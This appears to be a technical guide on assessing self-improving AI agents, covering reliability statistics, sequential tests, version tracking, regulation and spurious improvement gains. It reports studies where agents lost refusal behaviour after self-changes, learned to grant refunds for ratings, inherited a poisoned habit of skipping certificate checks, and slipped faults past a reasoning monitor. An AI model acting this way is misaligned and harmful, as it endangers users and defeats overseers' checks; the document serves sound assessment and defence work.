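Testing a version for a rate of failure requires statistics. If the version fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula for programs that receive a stream of inputs. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which the chance of n successes is only 5%:

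(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten successes with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. A system that failed more often than that would produce ten successes in a row less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of how often the system fails. For a larger number of successes n, it is close to 3/n.

The last column of the table shows how long the trials would take for a support agent that handles 40 requests an hour, if someone checks every reply.

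| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 40 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 1.5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 7.5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 3 days |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 31 days |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 8.5 years |

An agent that rewrites its prompt every week would never complete a 31-day test on one version.

The draft specification's audits of the last ten changes can support only a weak conclusion. Even if all ten went through the test gate correctly, under this bound up to 26% of the system's changes could still be skipping it. If one change in ten skipped the gate, an audit of ten would find nothing wrong 35% of the time.

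Even these figures hold only if the ten changes are independent examples of a stable process. But the latest ten may all be minor edits to the same prompt. An operator who knows the rule could also make ten trivial changes just before the audit.

The audit can give a complete answer about those ten changes, but generalising from them is harder. Suppose the system made 200 changes in a year and five skipped the gate. A random sample of ten would miss all five 77% of the time. But the state history audit is a mechanical comparison with a table, so a program could check all 200 with little effort. Sampling makes more sense for checks that take more work, such as rollback drills. Naik and colleagues require five repetitions for each scenario, which leaves an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate even if every drill succeeds.

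One failure raises the number of trials needed to support a 5% bound from 59 to 93. However, an assessor who plans 59 trials and sees one failure can't then extend the test to 93, because this gives the system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass the 59-trial test 4.8% of the time and the extended version 7.5% of the time.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

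Sequential testing lets an assessor check the results after every trial, because its stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies one of Abraham Wald's sequential tests to AI agents.

AgentAssay gives three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its version with a fixed number of trials, an agent passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. The lower end is about 79% after 50 trials and about 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 trials, it just exceeds 85%, so the agent passes.

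The sequential test needs two success rates, one that is acceptable and one that is clearly too low. With rates of 90% and 80%, the score starts at 0 and changes after each trial:

success: add ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118

failure: add ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693

The error settings determine when to stop. Bhardwaj allows a 5% risk of failing an agent that meets the requirement (α = 0.05) and a 10% risk of passing one at the lower rate (β = 0.10). The limits are then

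pass if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

fail if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89

Twenty successes in a row therefore produce a pass, and five failures in a row produce a fail. Each failure cancels about six successes.

Wald's approximation gives an average of about 54 trials for this test if the true success rate is either 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 for an agent at 80%, but this does not follow from the formula in the paper. An agent at around 85% takes longest, averaging about 80 trials, because its results do not clearly favour either rate. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 100 trials.

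In Bhardwaj's experiments on online shopping, customer support and programming, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100. However, every agent passed every trial, and a pass takes the fewest trials when that happens. The experiments show how quickly the test passes agents that do not fail, but not whether it catches an agent that has got worse. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

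An assessor may also want different error settings. Butler and Finelli call the risk of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. AgentAssay's settings allow twice as much consumer's risk as producer's risk. Reducing the consumer's risk from 10% to 1% would raise the minimum number of trials needed for a pass from 20 to 39.

Each of AgentAssay's tests repeats one scenario, so 22 successes show only that the agent handles that scenario reliably. Testing more scenarios raises the chance of wrongly failing the agent at least once. If it only just meets the requirement in each of 50 independent scenarios, and each test has a 5% risk of wrongly failing it, that chance is 92%. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence to declare a failure in each test.

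Repeated trials may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If the company hosting the model stores its answers and returns the same one for an identical request, 22 trials may provide no more evidence than one. The company may update the model partway through a test. Bhardwaj recommends varying the model's settings and finishing each test in less time than usually passes between updates.

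### When failures must be very rare

Some requirements are much stricter than a 1% failure rate. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

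Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run for t hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs an even chance of a million more must essentially have believed before the test that the program would last that long.

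Other evidence can justify some initial confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is usually far less than needed. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of n earlier projects, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control program, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

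Redundancy helps less than it appears to. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that run once a second and vote on the answer. Each fails once in a million runs, and the vote fails if two fail together. The chance of a wrong vote in any hour is about 1 in 100 million if their failures are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. A panel of similar language models that judge answers has the same weakness.

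As an exception to these arguments, Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate very high reliability if a system runs rarely in use but the tester can run it quickly. A rollback function may be such a system. Supporting a bound of one failure in 10,000 rollbacks requires 29,956 successful drills, which would take about 2,500 years at one drill a month but three and a half days at ten seconds a drill on a test copy. The drills would have to represent the faults, data and traffic that the function meets in use, since repeating one drill 29,956 times might test the same path every time.

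*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and Ashmore worries that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that others drew broader conclusions from the original argument. Some practitioners rejected numerical claims about design faults altogether, while others used the argument to defend certifying aircraft software without such numbers. Many readers also believed that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the limit depends on the system, the available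 evidence and the budget. They still prefer to state uncertainty as a probability, even if it shows little reason for confidence.

Faster computers have made much larger tests possible since 1993, but with larger tests, more of the remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the program that judges the results. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a system is as likely to be faulty as sound, and sees a 1% chance that the judging program cannot detect the fault. Even unlimited clean runs would leave about a 1% chance that the system is faulty. At that point, checking the judging program is more useful than running more tests.

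Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish a low failure rate from the probability of perfection, the chance that software has no faults. Careful development and proof are evidence of perfection but do not directly establish a failure rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that a short piece of rollback code has no faults can be at least 90% sure that no fault in the code will make it fail, however often it runs. Like other arguments from design, this works best for small components with exact rules.

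### Ordinary use and targeted tests

The zero-failure bound applies to real use only if the trials are representative of that use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. They regard stress testing, which puts software under unusually heavy demands, mainly as a way to find faults rather than to measure reliability.

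A support agent might refuse half of all valid refund requests from customers who paid by gift card. If these make up 1 in 2,000 requests, the fault affects 1 in 4,000. A random sample of 299 requests would have only a 7% chance of including one of these errors. Twenty test requests of this kind would almost certainly expose the fault, with around ten refusals.

The 50% failure rate in the targeted test applies only to requests that involve gift cards. To estimate how much this fault adds to the agent's overall failure rate in ordinary use, the assessor multiplies 50% by the share of requests that involve gift cards, 0.05%, which gives 0.025%. This estimate is reliable only if the share comes from records of ordinary use, the test requests resemble real ones, and the system behaves the same way in the test as in service.

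The form of the requirement determines which figure matters. If the agent must never refuse a valid refund, one refusal in the targeted test is enough for a verdict of "violated". If the agent is allowed errors in up to 1% of requests, this fault alone does not exceed the limit, though the assessor should still report it.

Records of live operation can be used to estimate how often a fault occurs without new trials. Bhardwaj notes that a violation in a stored trace is a real one, and that traces drawn at random from ordinary use can give an unbiased estimate. But if the operator kept only the conversations that led to complaints, the estimate would be too high. Many messages from one long conversation also count for less than the same number from separate customers, because one misunderstanding can affect every reply. Until a new version has run, stored traces cannot show how it will behave.

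Records can also indicate how much of a system's behaviour has yet to appear. AgentAssay borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from the ones they have seen only once or twice. If an agent has used d different sequences of actions and tools, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

For example, if the traces contain 40 different sequences, of which 12 occurred once and 6 occurred twice, the estimate is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so about 12 sequences would be missing from the records. The estimate is better treated as a minimum, since an agent working on open-ended tasks may have no fixed number of sequences. The assessor can base targeted tests on the rare sequences, for instance by changing the order of two tool calls or making one fail.

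## Does earlier evidence still hold after the system changes itself?

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. After the system changes itself, the result still holds only if the change didn't affect anything the result depended on. A system may change several times a week, and an assessor can't repeat every test each time, so the assessor needs a way to decide which results to keep.

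### What to record with each result

Version binding gives an assessor the information needed to decide whether an earlier result still holds. It means recording, with each result, an identifier for every part of the system that could have affected it, including the model, prompts, skills, memory, tools, surrounding code and permissions. A label such as "version 12" is not enough, because an improver can edit a skill file or a tool without changing the label. A file's identifier can be a digital fingerprint. The assessor also identifies the improver, the parent version, the revision of the specification, the test cases and the judge that scored them.

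A fingerprint shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. A support agent that writes a note after every conversation would have a new fingerprint dozens of times a day. If the notes contain only facts, such as delivery addresses, the assessor can test the agent with several sets of notes and treat the result as valid while the rule for storing and retrieving them stays the same. Relying on that rule is not safe if the agent also stores lessons about how to handle requests, because a new lesson can change its behaviour as much as a new prompt. Pu and colleagues similarly point out that a growing library of skills can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

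### Deciding which results to keep

Suppose version 12 of the support agent loads a customer's own notes before each reply. The improver changes only this rule, so that version 13 also loads notes about similar complaints from other customers, because these often contain a solution. The assessor has five results for version 12 and lists what each one depended on.

| Result for version 12 | What it depended on | Decision for version 13 |
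|---|---|---|
| The release code refused a prompt that had failed its tests | Release code | Keep |
| In 300 attempts, the agent never revealed one customer's details to another | Model, prompt and the notes it loads | Retest |
| The agent gave correct refund answers in 294 of 300 held-out cases | Model, prompt and the notes it loads | Retest |
| After a planted fault, the old prompt returned on every route | Accuracy check, router and stored prompts | Keep |
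| A trial deletion of an order failed | Permissions of the agent's database login | Keep |

The privacy result clearly no longer holds, because version 12 was given no other customer's notes, whereas version 13 may be given several. Rerunning the same 300 attempts may not be enough. Their author had no reason to ask how the company had solved the problem for other people, so the assessor should add such questions.

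The refund result may lapse too, though this is less obvious because the refund policy is in the prompt, which has not changed. The model reads the prompt and the notes together, so a note about an exceptional refund for one customer could lead the agent to promise the same to another.

The other three results concern code and permissions that work the same way whatever the model reads. Keeping them is reasonable only if the list of dependencies is right, which the assessor can check by repeating a quick test, such as the trial deletion. If the deletion now succeeds, something outside the list has changed, and the assessor should look again at the other results they kept.

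*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for documents, software and other things that agents build. A revision can make earlier checks out of date, but a developer with records linking requirements, actions and observations can recheck the affected parts without discarding the rest.

### Changes to the improver or the evaluator

If the improver had changed only its own method for choosing changes, all five results would still describe the version in service, but evidence about its successors would be weaker. For example, if 48 of the last 50 changes did no harm, that record would be a weaker basis for predicting the next change, because a different procedure made those 50. If the change extended to the release code, the assessor would also have to repeat the test of whether that code refuses a failed prompt.

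Replacing the evaluator makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose the old evaluator gave version 12 a score of 88 and the new one gives version 13 a score of 91. Pu and colleagues recommend scoring the same frozen versions with both evaluators. If the new one gives version 12 a score of 93, the apparent gain of 3 points is a loss of 2 on the new scale. Scoring with both evaluators makes the scores comparable but not necessarily accurate.

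Pu and colleagues recommend retesting the log's coverage after a change to logging. The assessor can do this by carrying out a known action and checking whether it appears in the log.

### Requirements that the system stops meeting

A change can cause a violation even if it seems unrelated to the requirement. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such unintended deterioration, which they call "misevolution", after changes to agents' memory, workflow, weights and tools.

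In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and stored strategies drawn from its attempts. When tested with requests for harmful code, it refused 99.4% before the repairs and 54.4% with the stored strategies loaded. If a specification had required a refusal rate of at least 95%, the verdict would have changed from "met" to "violated" without any change to the model.

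Reading a change may not reveal its effect. In the workflow experiment, software rearranged a series of model calls to do better on short programming exercises. The original single step refused 36.3% of the harmful requests, while the best arrangement after 20 iterations refused 5.6%. That arrangement produced three answers independently and then combined them. This looks harmless, but the combining step could favour a more detailed answer, which was often more dangerous when the request was harmful.

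The timing of the decline also differed. Shao and colleagues tested a model every 10 steps as it trained for 200 steps on tasks it had written itself, and its safety declined gradually. A simulated customer service agent that learned through memory stayed stable until round 60 of 100, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This test used only ten questions at each checkpoint, so round 60 has no general significance, but the sudden drop shows why an assessor should retest after an agent stores a new lesson and not only at fixed intervals.

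Repairs may restore only part of the earlier behaviour. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. An assessor therefore has to test whether the repaired system meets the requirement.

Comparing a system with an unchanged copy can show whether its self-made changes caused a failure. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, calendars and medical information. In each of 48 sequences, an assistant worked through five everyday tasks and could change its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave it five safety tasks, for instance by giving it a chance to disclose information the recipient did not need.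 A copy that had never changed itself attempted the same tasks. With three language models, this made 720 safety tasks.

The changed assistants completed 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of the safety tests. The unchanged copies failed none, because Das and colleagues used software to search for tasks that the unchanged copy handled safely and the changed assistant did not. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks the search tried, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged copies 24%. Since these tasks also came from a search for failures, neither percentage is an estimate of how often assistants fail in everyday use.

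In 514 of the candidate tasks, only the changed assistant failed, but in 242, only the unchanged copy failed. A single failure after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it, and the assessor should run both versions several times. Even a consistent difference can be attributed only to the changes as a whole. To test whether one particular change is responsible, the assessor needs a copy that differs only in that change.

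Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One revised tool removed private details only on request instead of by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read one model's reasoning. It caught 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions but only 55% after changes to tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool, so the assessor needs to check what a changed tool returns.

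An operator can guard against such losses by testing what already worked before adopting a change. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the overall score must rise:

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Z is the share of tasks that the current agent fails, and L is how much the change adds to the overall score through those tasks. The operator sets δ, the largest average change, up or down, that they will accept on the tasks the agent already passes. If the agent fails 20% of tasks, the change adds 6 points through them, and δ is 5 points, then the overall gain is at least 6 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points. After adopting the change, the operator has to measure again which tasks the agent fails, because they will compare the next candidate with the new version.

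This condition limits the drop in the average score, but not the drop on any single requirement. If 1% of the tasks that the agent already handles test privacy, the new version could fail every privacy task and lower the average by only 1 point, well within the limit of 5.

### An instruction that survived clean training

In the poisoning experiment mentioned earlier, from *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave self-modifying coding agents a benchmark of five tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS, the secure form of web connection. A program normally checks the server's certificate to confirm it has reached the right server. In the poisoned benchmark, no recognised authority had signed the certificates, so an agent could pass only by writing code that skipped the check.

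The researchers then gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks with valid certificates, three times each. Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement procedure, wrote insecure code all 30 times in each of two separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it had instead evolved on the same benchmark with valid certificates, it wrote insecure code 0 times out of 30. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) was equally vulnerable. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to poison, apparently because its instructions call for general improvements and discourage changes that suit one benchmark. The attack worked only after the researchers altered those instructions, and then with only one of three language models.

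To see whether the fault would last, Roesner and Kohno took one poisoned agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
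| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise skipping the check | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents ended with perfect scores on the clean tasks while still writing insecure code. A program that skips the certificate check still works when the certificate is valid, so the clean tasks could not detect the fault. The security benchmark also failed to detect it, because its certificate task did not mention HTTPS, and without that cue the agent often wrote safe code.

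Even a result of 0 out of 30 does not prove that the fault is gone. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction, but SICA kept a version of it that applied only to certain certificates. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new, safe one. These results come from one agent per system and a benchmark containing only poisoned tasks, so the effect of a few poisoned tasks among many ordinary ones is unknown.

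If version 5 of a system evolved on a poisoned benchmark, later versions' passing results are reassuring only if the tests could have exposed the inherited fault. Removing the benchmark prevents new contamination, but the operator still has to find and remove what earlier versions learned from it.

### A violation partway through

Pu and colleagues set out a rule for assessing a trajectory, which is the sequence of a system's versions over a period chosen in advance. A trajectory passes only if every mandatory requirement holds at every scheduled assessment. For example, if a specification prohibits disclosing customer data and version 4 discloses an address, the whole trajectory fails, even if versions 1 and 7 pass their tests.

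The rule suits a claim about a period, such as "the system conformed from January to March", because repairing version 4 does not undo the disclosure. But if the specification covers only the version now in service, version 7 may still conform. The assessment report has to state which claim the verdict is about.

The rule also prevents good average results from hiding failures. Suppose an assessor starts ten copies of the system and lets each evolve separately. If each of five requirements holds in nine of the ten trajectories, but each fails in a different one, only five trajectories satisfy all five requirements. Pu and colleagues recommend reporting this joint figure with its uncertainty, and marking an incomplete assessment as "not evaluated".

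More checks mean more chances to pass a faulty version by mistake. Assessing five requirements in each of 20 versions takes 100 checks. One simple way to keep the total risk of a wrong pass to 5% is to allow each check a risk of 0.05%. If every requirement allows a failure rate of up to 1%, each check then needs 757 consecutive successes, up from 299.

Scheduled assessments can also miss a version that goes live and is replaced between them. To support a claim about the whole period, evaluators therefore need to either test every version that entered service or have records that would show a violation in ordinary operation.

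### Carrying a reliability record forward

An operator may have years of good results for one version and only a few hours for the next. Some standards, such as the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, accept evidence from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They think it reasonable to object that this is too strict, because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. But it is difficult to work out how much the old evidence is still worth.

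Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what an assessor can conclude from the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one. Let p be the old system's probability of failing on a request, which the assessor knows, and let c be their confidence that the new system is no worse. Then

expected failure rate of the new system ≤ cp + (1 − c)

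The second term covers the case where the belief is wrong and the new system fails every time. If the old version failed once in 1,000 requests and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is no worse, the limit is 5.1%, about 50 times the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 5% doubt.

Testing the new version quickly reduces the effect of that doubt. For n trials without a failure, a formula that Littlewood and colleagues review gives

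expected failure rate ≤ [c·p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)·z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is the failure rate above p that makes the result as large as possible. This worst case is a version bad enough to matter but good enough to have a fair chance of passing n trials. The table applies both formulas to an old failure rate of 0.1%.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No trials | 10 clean trials | 100 clean trials |
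|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | 0.90% | 0.18% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An observer with no initial opinion would expect a failure rate of about 1% after 100 clean trials, so the old record can be valuable. But even complete confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one does not bring the limit below the old failure rate, because the two may be equally good. The trials must meet the same conditions as for the zero-failure bound, and the assessor must know the old failure rate exactly.

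Assessors sometimes use their beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of 10% or 0.01%, and the change would reduce a 10% rate to 1% but leave a 0.01% rate unchanged. After 100 trials without a failure, starting from the old beliefs gives an expected failure rate of about 0.01%, but the correct figure is 0.28%. The improvement makes a bad system harder to detect, because a system that fails 10% of the time would almost certainly fail during the trials, whereas one that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing them all.

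The confidence c needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues explain that confidence in a repair should depend on how often similar repairs have made a system less reliable. The argument for confidence is stronger when developers add an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. A rewritten prompt could cause new failures, so an assessor would have to rely mainly on the improver's past record, which becomes less relevant if the improver changes.

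Confidence also falls over a series of changes. If an assessor is 95% confident that each of ten changes did no harm, their confidence that all ten were harmless could be as low as 50%. Assessors therefore need to supplement the old record regularly with trials of newer versions. The judgement that a new version is "no worse" must also be about the requirement in question. The changed assistants in SEABench completed more tasks, but that would not have justified assuming that a good privacy record still held.

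### How regulators and standards bodies handle change

Regulators face the same problem when a product changes after approval. They can require a new assessment for every change, approve some changes in advance, or keep measuring the product in use.

| Scheme | What triggers reassessment | What documents alone can settle |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan, if the ordinary rules require a new submission | Whether the planned changes and their tests are acceptable |
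| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Whether the provider planned the change; for many systems, the provider's review of its own documents is also part of the assessment |
| Continuous auditing | A scheduled date, a model update, a shift in the data or unusual performance | Which requirements, measurements and thresholds apply |

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device, it can also approve certain future changes to it. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. A 2022 law provides for such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

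A change that follows the plan and passes its tests does not need a new submission. The FDA reviews the plan before those changes exist, and the manufacturer later runs the tests and keeps the results. The approach works best for narrow changes that someone can specify in advance. If the support agent were a medical device, a plan could allow it to keep a patient's notes for longer if the change passes a privacy test. Loading other patients' notes would fall outside that plan.

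The EU AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Providers of many high-risk systems can carry out the assessment themselves by checking their quality management and technical documentation. For some biometric systems, an outside body must review these and can run its own tests. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so an assessor should confirm the date for the system being assessed.

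Continuous auditing repeats the measurements while the system is in use. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) announced its specification for this, TS 104 008, on 29 January 2026, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026). AI Standards Hub's entry, last updated in April 2026, lists it as published. ETSI presents it as a way to turn the AI Act's requirements into checks that providers can monitor continuously, but it is a technical specification, not a law.

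Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes an audit that runs in repeated cycles. The provider first translates each requirement into risks, measurements and thresholds. Software then collects evidence such as logs, test results and data samples, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The next cycle after a repair tests whether it worked. The provider can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the reports and evidence.

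Under this arrangement, the usual triggers could miss the support agent's new memory rule, because the model has not changed and performance may look normal until someone asks about another customer. The operator would also have to treat a change to the memory rules as a trigger. An outside auditor would still need an independent record, because the provider runs the measurement system.

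## How can an assessor tell whether the improvement process works?

A specification may require a self-improving system to get better as well as to stay within limits. A contract for the support agent might require that "accepted changes raise performance" or that "the system gets better at improving". These requirements need different evidence because the first concerns the agent's performance and the second concerns the improver's skill.

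### Five claims about improvement

Chen and colleagues separate one claim about the product of self-improvement from four claims about the process. The table applies these claims to a support agent that changed itself from January to June.

| Claim | Example of a requirement | Observation needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The June agent is more accurate than the January agent | Both versions, frozen, attempt the same held-out tasks | A long list of accepted changes |
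| Accumulating gains | Accuracy rises from month to month | A saved version from each month attempts the same held-out tasks | A test of the June version only |
| Repeatable gains | The process improves the agent whenever it starts from the January version | Two or more complete runs from that version, with held-out tests of each result | Repeated tests of one final version |
| Better improver | The June improver produces better successors than the January improver | Both improvers work on the same starting system with the same budget | A better agent |
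| Growing improver gains | Each new improver beats the last by a wider margin | A series of such comparisons, with the total cost | Scores that rise faster and faster |

In every case, the judge that scores the held-out tasks must not share the biases of the judge inside the loop.

A system can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Repeated runs might all end with a better agent even though each had bad months. An improver that never changes can satisfy the claims in the first three rows, so a system can meet a requirement for rising accuracy without recursive self-improvement.

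The wording "accepted changes raise performance" also needs settling before the assessment, because it could mean that every accepted change helps or that the changes help overall. If 19 changes each add a point and one removes a point, the system meets only the second reading.

### How worthless changes can look like progress

Suppose the support agent answers 80% of requests correctly, and its improver proposes 99 new prompts, all exactly as good as the original. The loop scores each prompt on 400 freshly drawn requests and adopts any prompt that beats the best score so far. These scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the loop will adopt some prompts that are no better than the original.

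Chen and colleagues work out how many. The first proposal competes only with the original prompt, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring higher. The loop accepts the second only if its score is the highest of three, which has a chance of 1 in 3. In general, proposal i has to beat i earlier scores and succeeds with probability 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

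The final version's recorded score is the highest of 100 scores. If the noise is normally distributed, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or 5 points here, above the original's score. The operator would report about four successful changes and a rise from 80% to 85%, but an independent audit would find no gain on average. About half of the expected acceptances fall within the first ten proposals, so the recorded scores climb quickly and then level off, much as they would if the agent were really learning.

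The calculation assumes that no proposal is better or worse than the original, that the errors in the scores are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, and that the loop accepts any higher score. It also assumes that the audit's errors average zero for whichever version the loop selects. Real loops usually score every proposal on the same cases, which makes the errors correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, equally good proposals would get identical scores and the loop would accept none. The figures are a benchmark for how misleading a log can be, not an estimate of the false gain in any particular system.

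An operator can measure the false gain directly with a null control, by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. If the null run shows a gain of 4 points, a gain of 5 points from the real loop is weak evidence of progress. A budget-matched comparison instead tests whether the loop does better than using the same resources another way, such as picking the best of many independent attempts.

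The effect also appeared in practice when researchers retested 23 of the best candidates in Athanor, a system that trains language models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Systems also adapt to the tasks they practise on. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its changes, but gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks.

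Testing only the final version can hide the fact that the improvement process has stopped working. Chen and colleagues describe a system for reading heart traces. Over three rounds, its error rate on its feedback cases fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. Its gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when its performance got worse on three of the seven. A single test at the end would have shown a large improvement over the original system, but not that nearly all of it came from the first two rounds.

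### Accepting changes when the test set is reused

Operators seldom have fresh test cases for every proposal. When a loop reuses the same cases, the improver can overfit to them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule, REUSE, that limits this overfitting. As with the sealed audit, the improver learns only which proposal, if any, the loop accepted, but it can use separate development data freely.

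The improver can then learn about the test set only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is limited. After nine rounds with one proposal each and two acceptances, there are 36 possible sequences, because the acceptances could have come in any two of the nine rounds. A given sequence leads to the same next proposal whatever the test set contains, so an ordinary statistical test of that proposal is valid. REUSE makes each test strict enough to cover every possible sequence.

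Let α be the total risk of error that the operator will accept over the whole run. In round t, after p acceptances and with K proposals in each round, each comparison gets a share of that risk:

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The shares for every comparison that could arise add up to at most α. In the main experiment, half of each share goes to the decision and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

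For tests that an agent either passes or fails, the decision depends only on the cases where the old and new versions get different results. If the versions were equally good, each would pass about half of these. The table shows how many the new version must pass if there are 30 such cases and α is 5%.

| Test | Wins needed out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A single comparison on fresh cases | 20 |
| REUSE, first round, one proposal | 23 |
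| REUSE, first round, eight proposals | 24 |
| REUSE, tenth round after two acceptances, one proposal a round | 28 |
| REUSE, tenth round after two acceptances, eight proposals a round | 30 |

In a test set of 300 cases, 23 wins and 7 losses is a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and 28 wins and 2 losses is a gain of 8.7. A small test set therefore soon becomes useless for confirming modest improvements. Some of this strictness is unavoidable. For one class of acceptance rules, Sun and colleagues prove that an improver can eventually get a useless change accepted, even if it sees only the decisions, when the threshold grows much more slowly than this with the number of acceptances.

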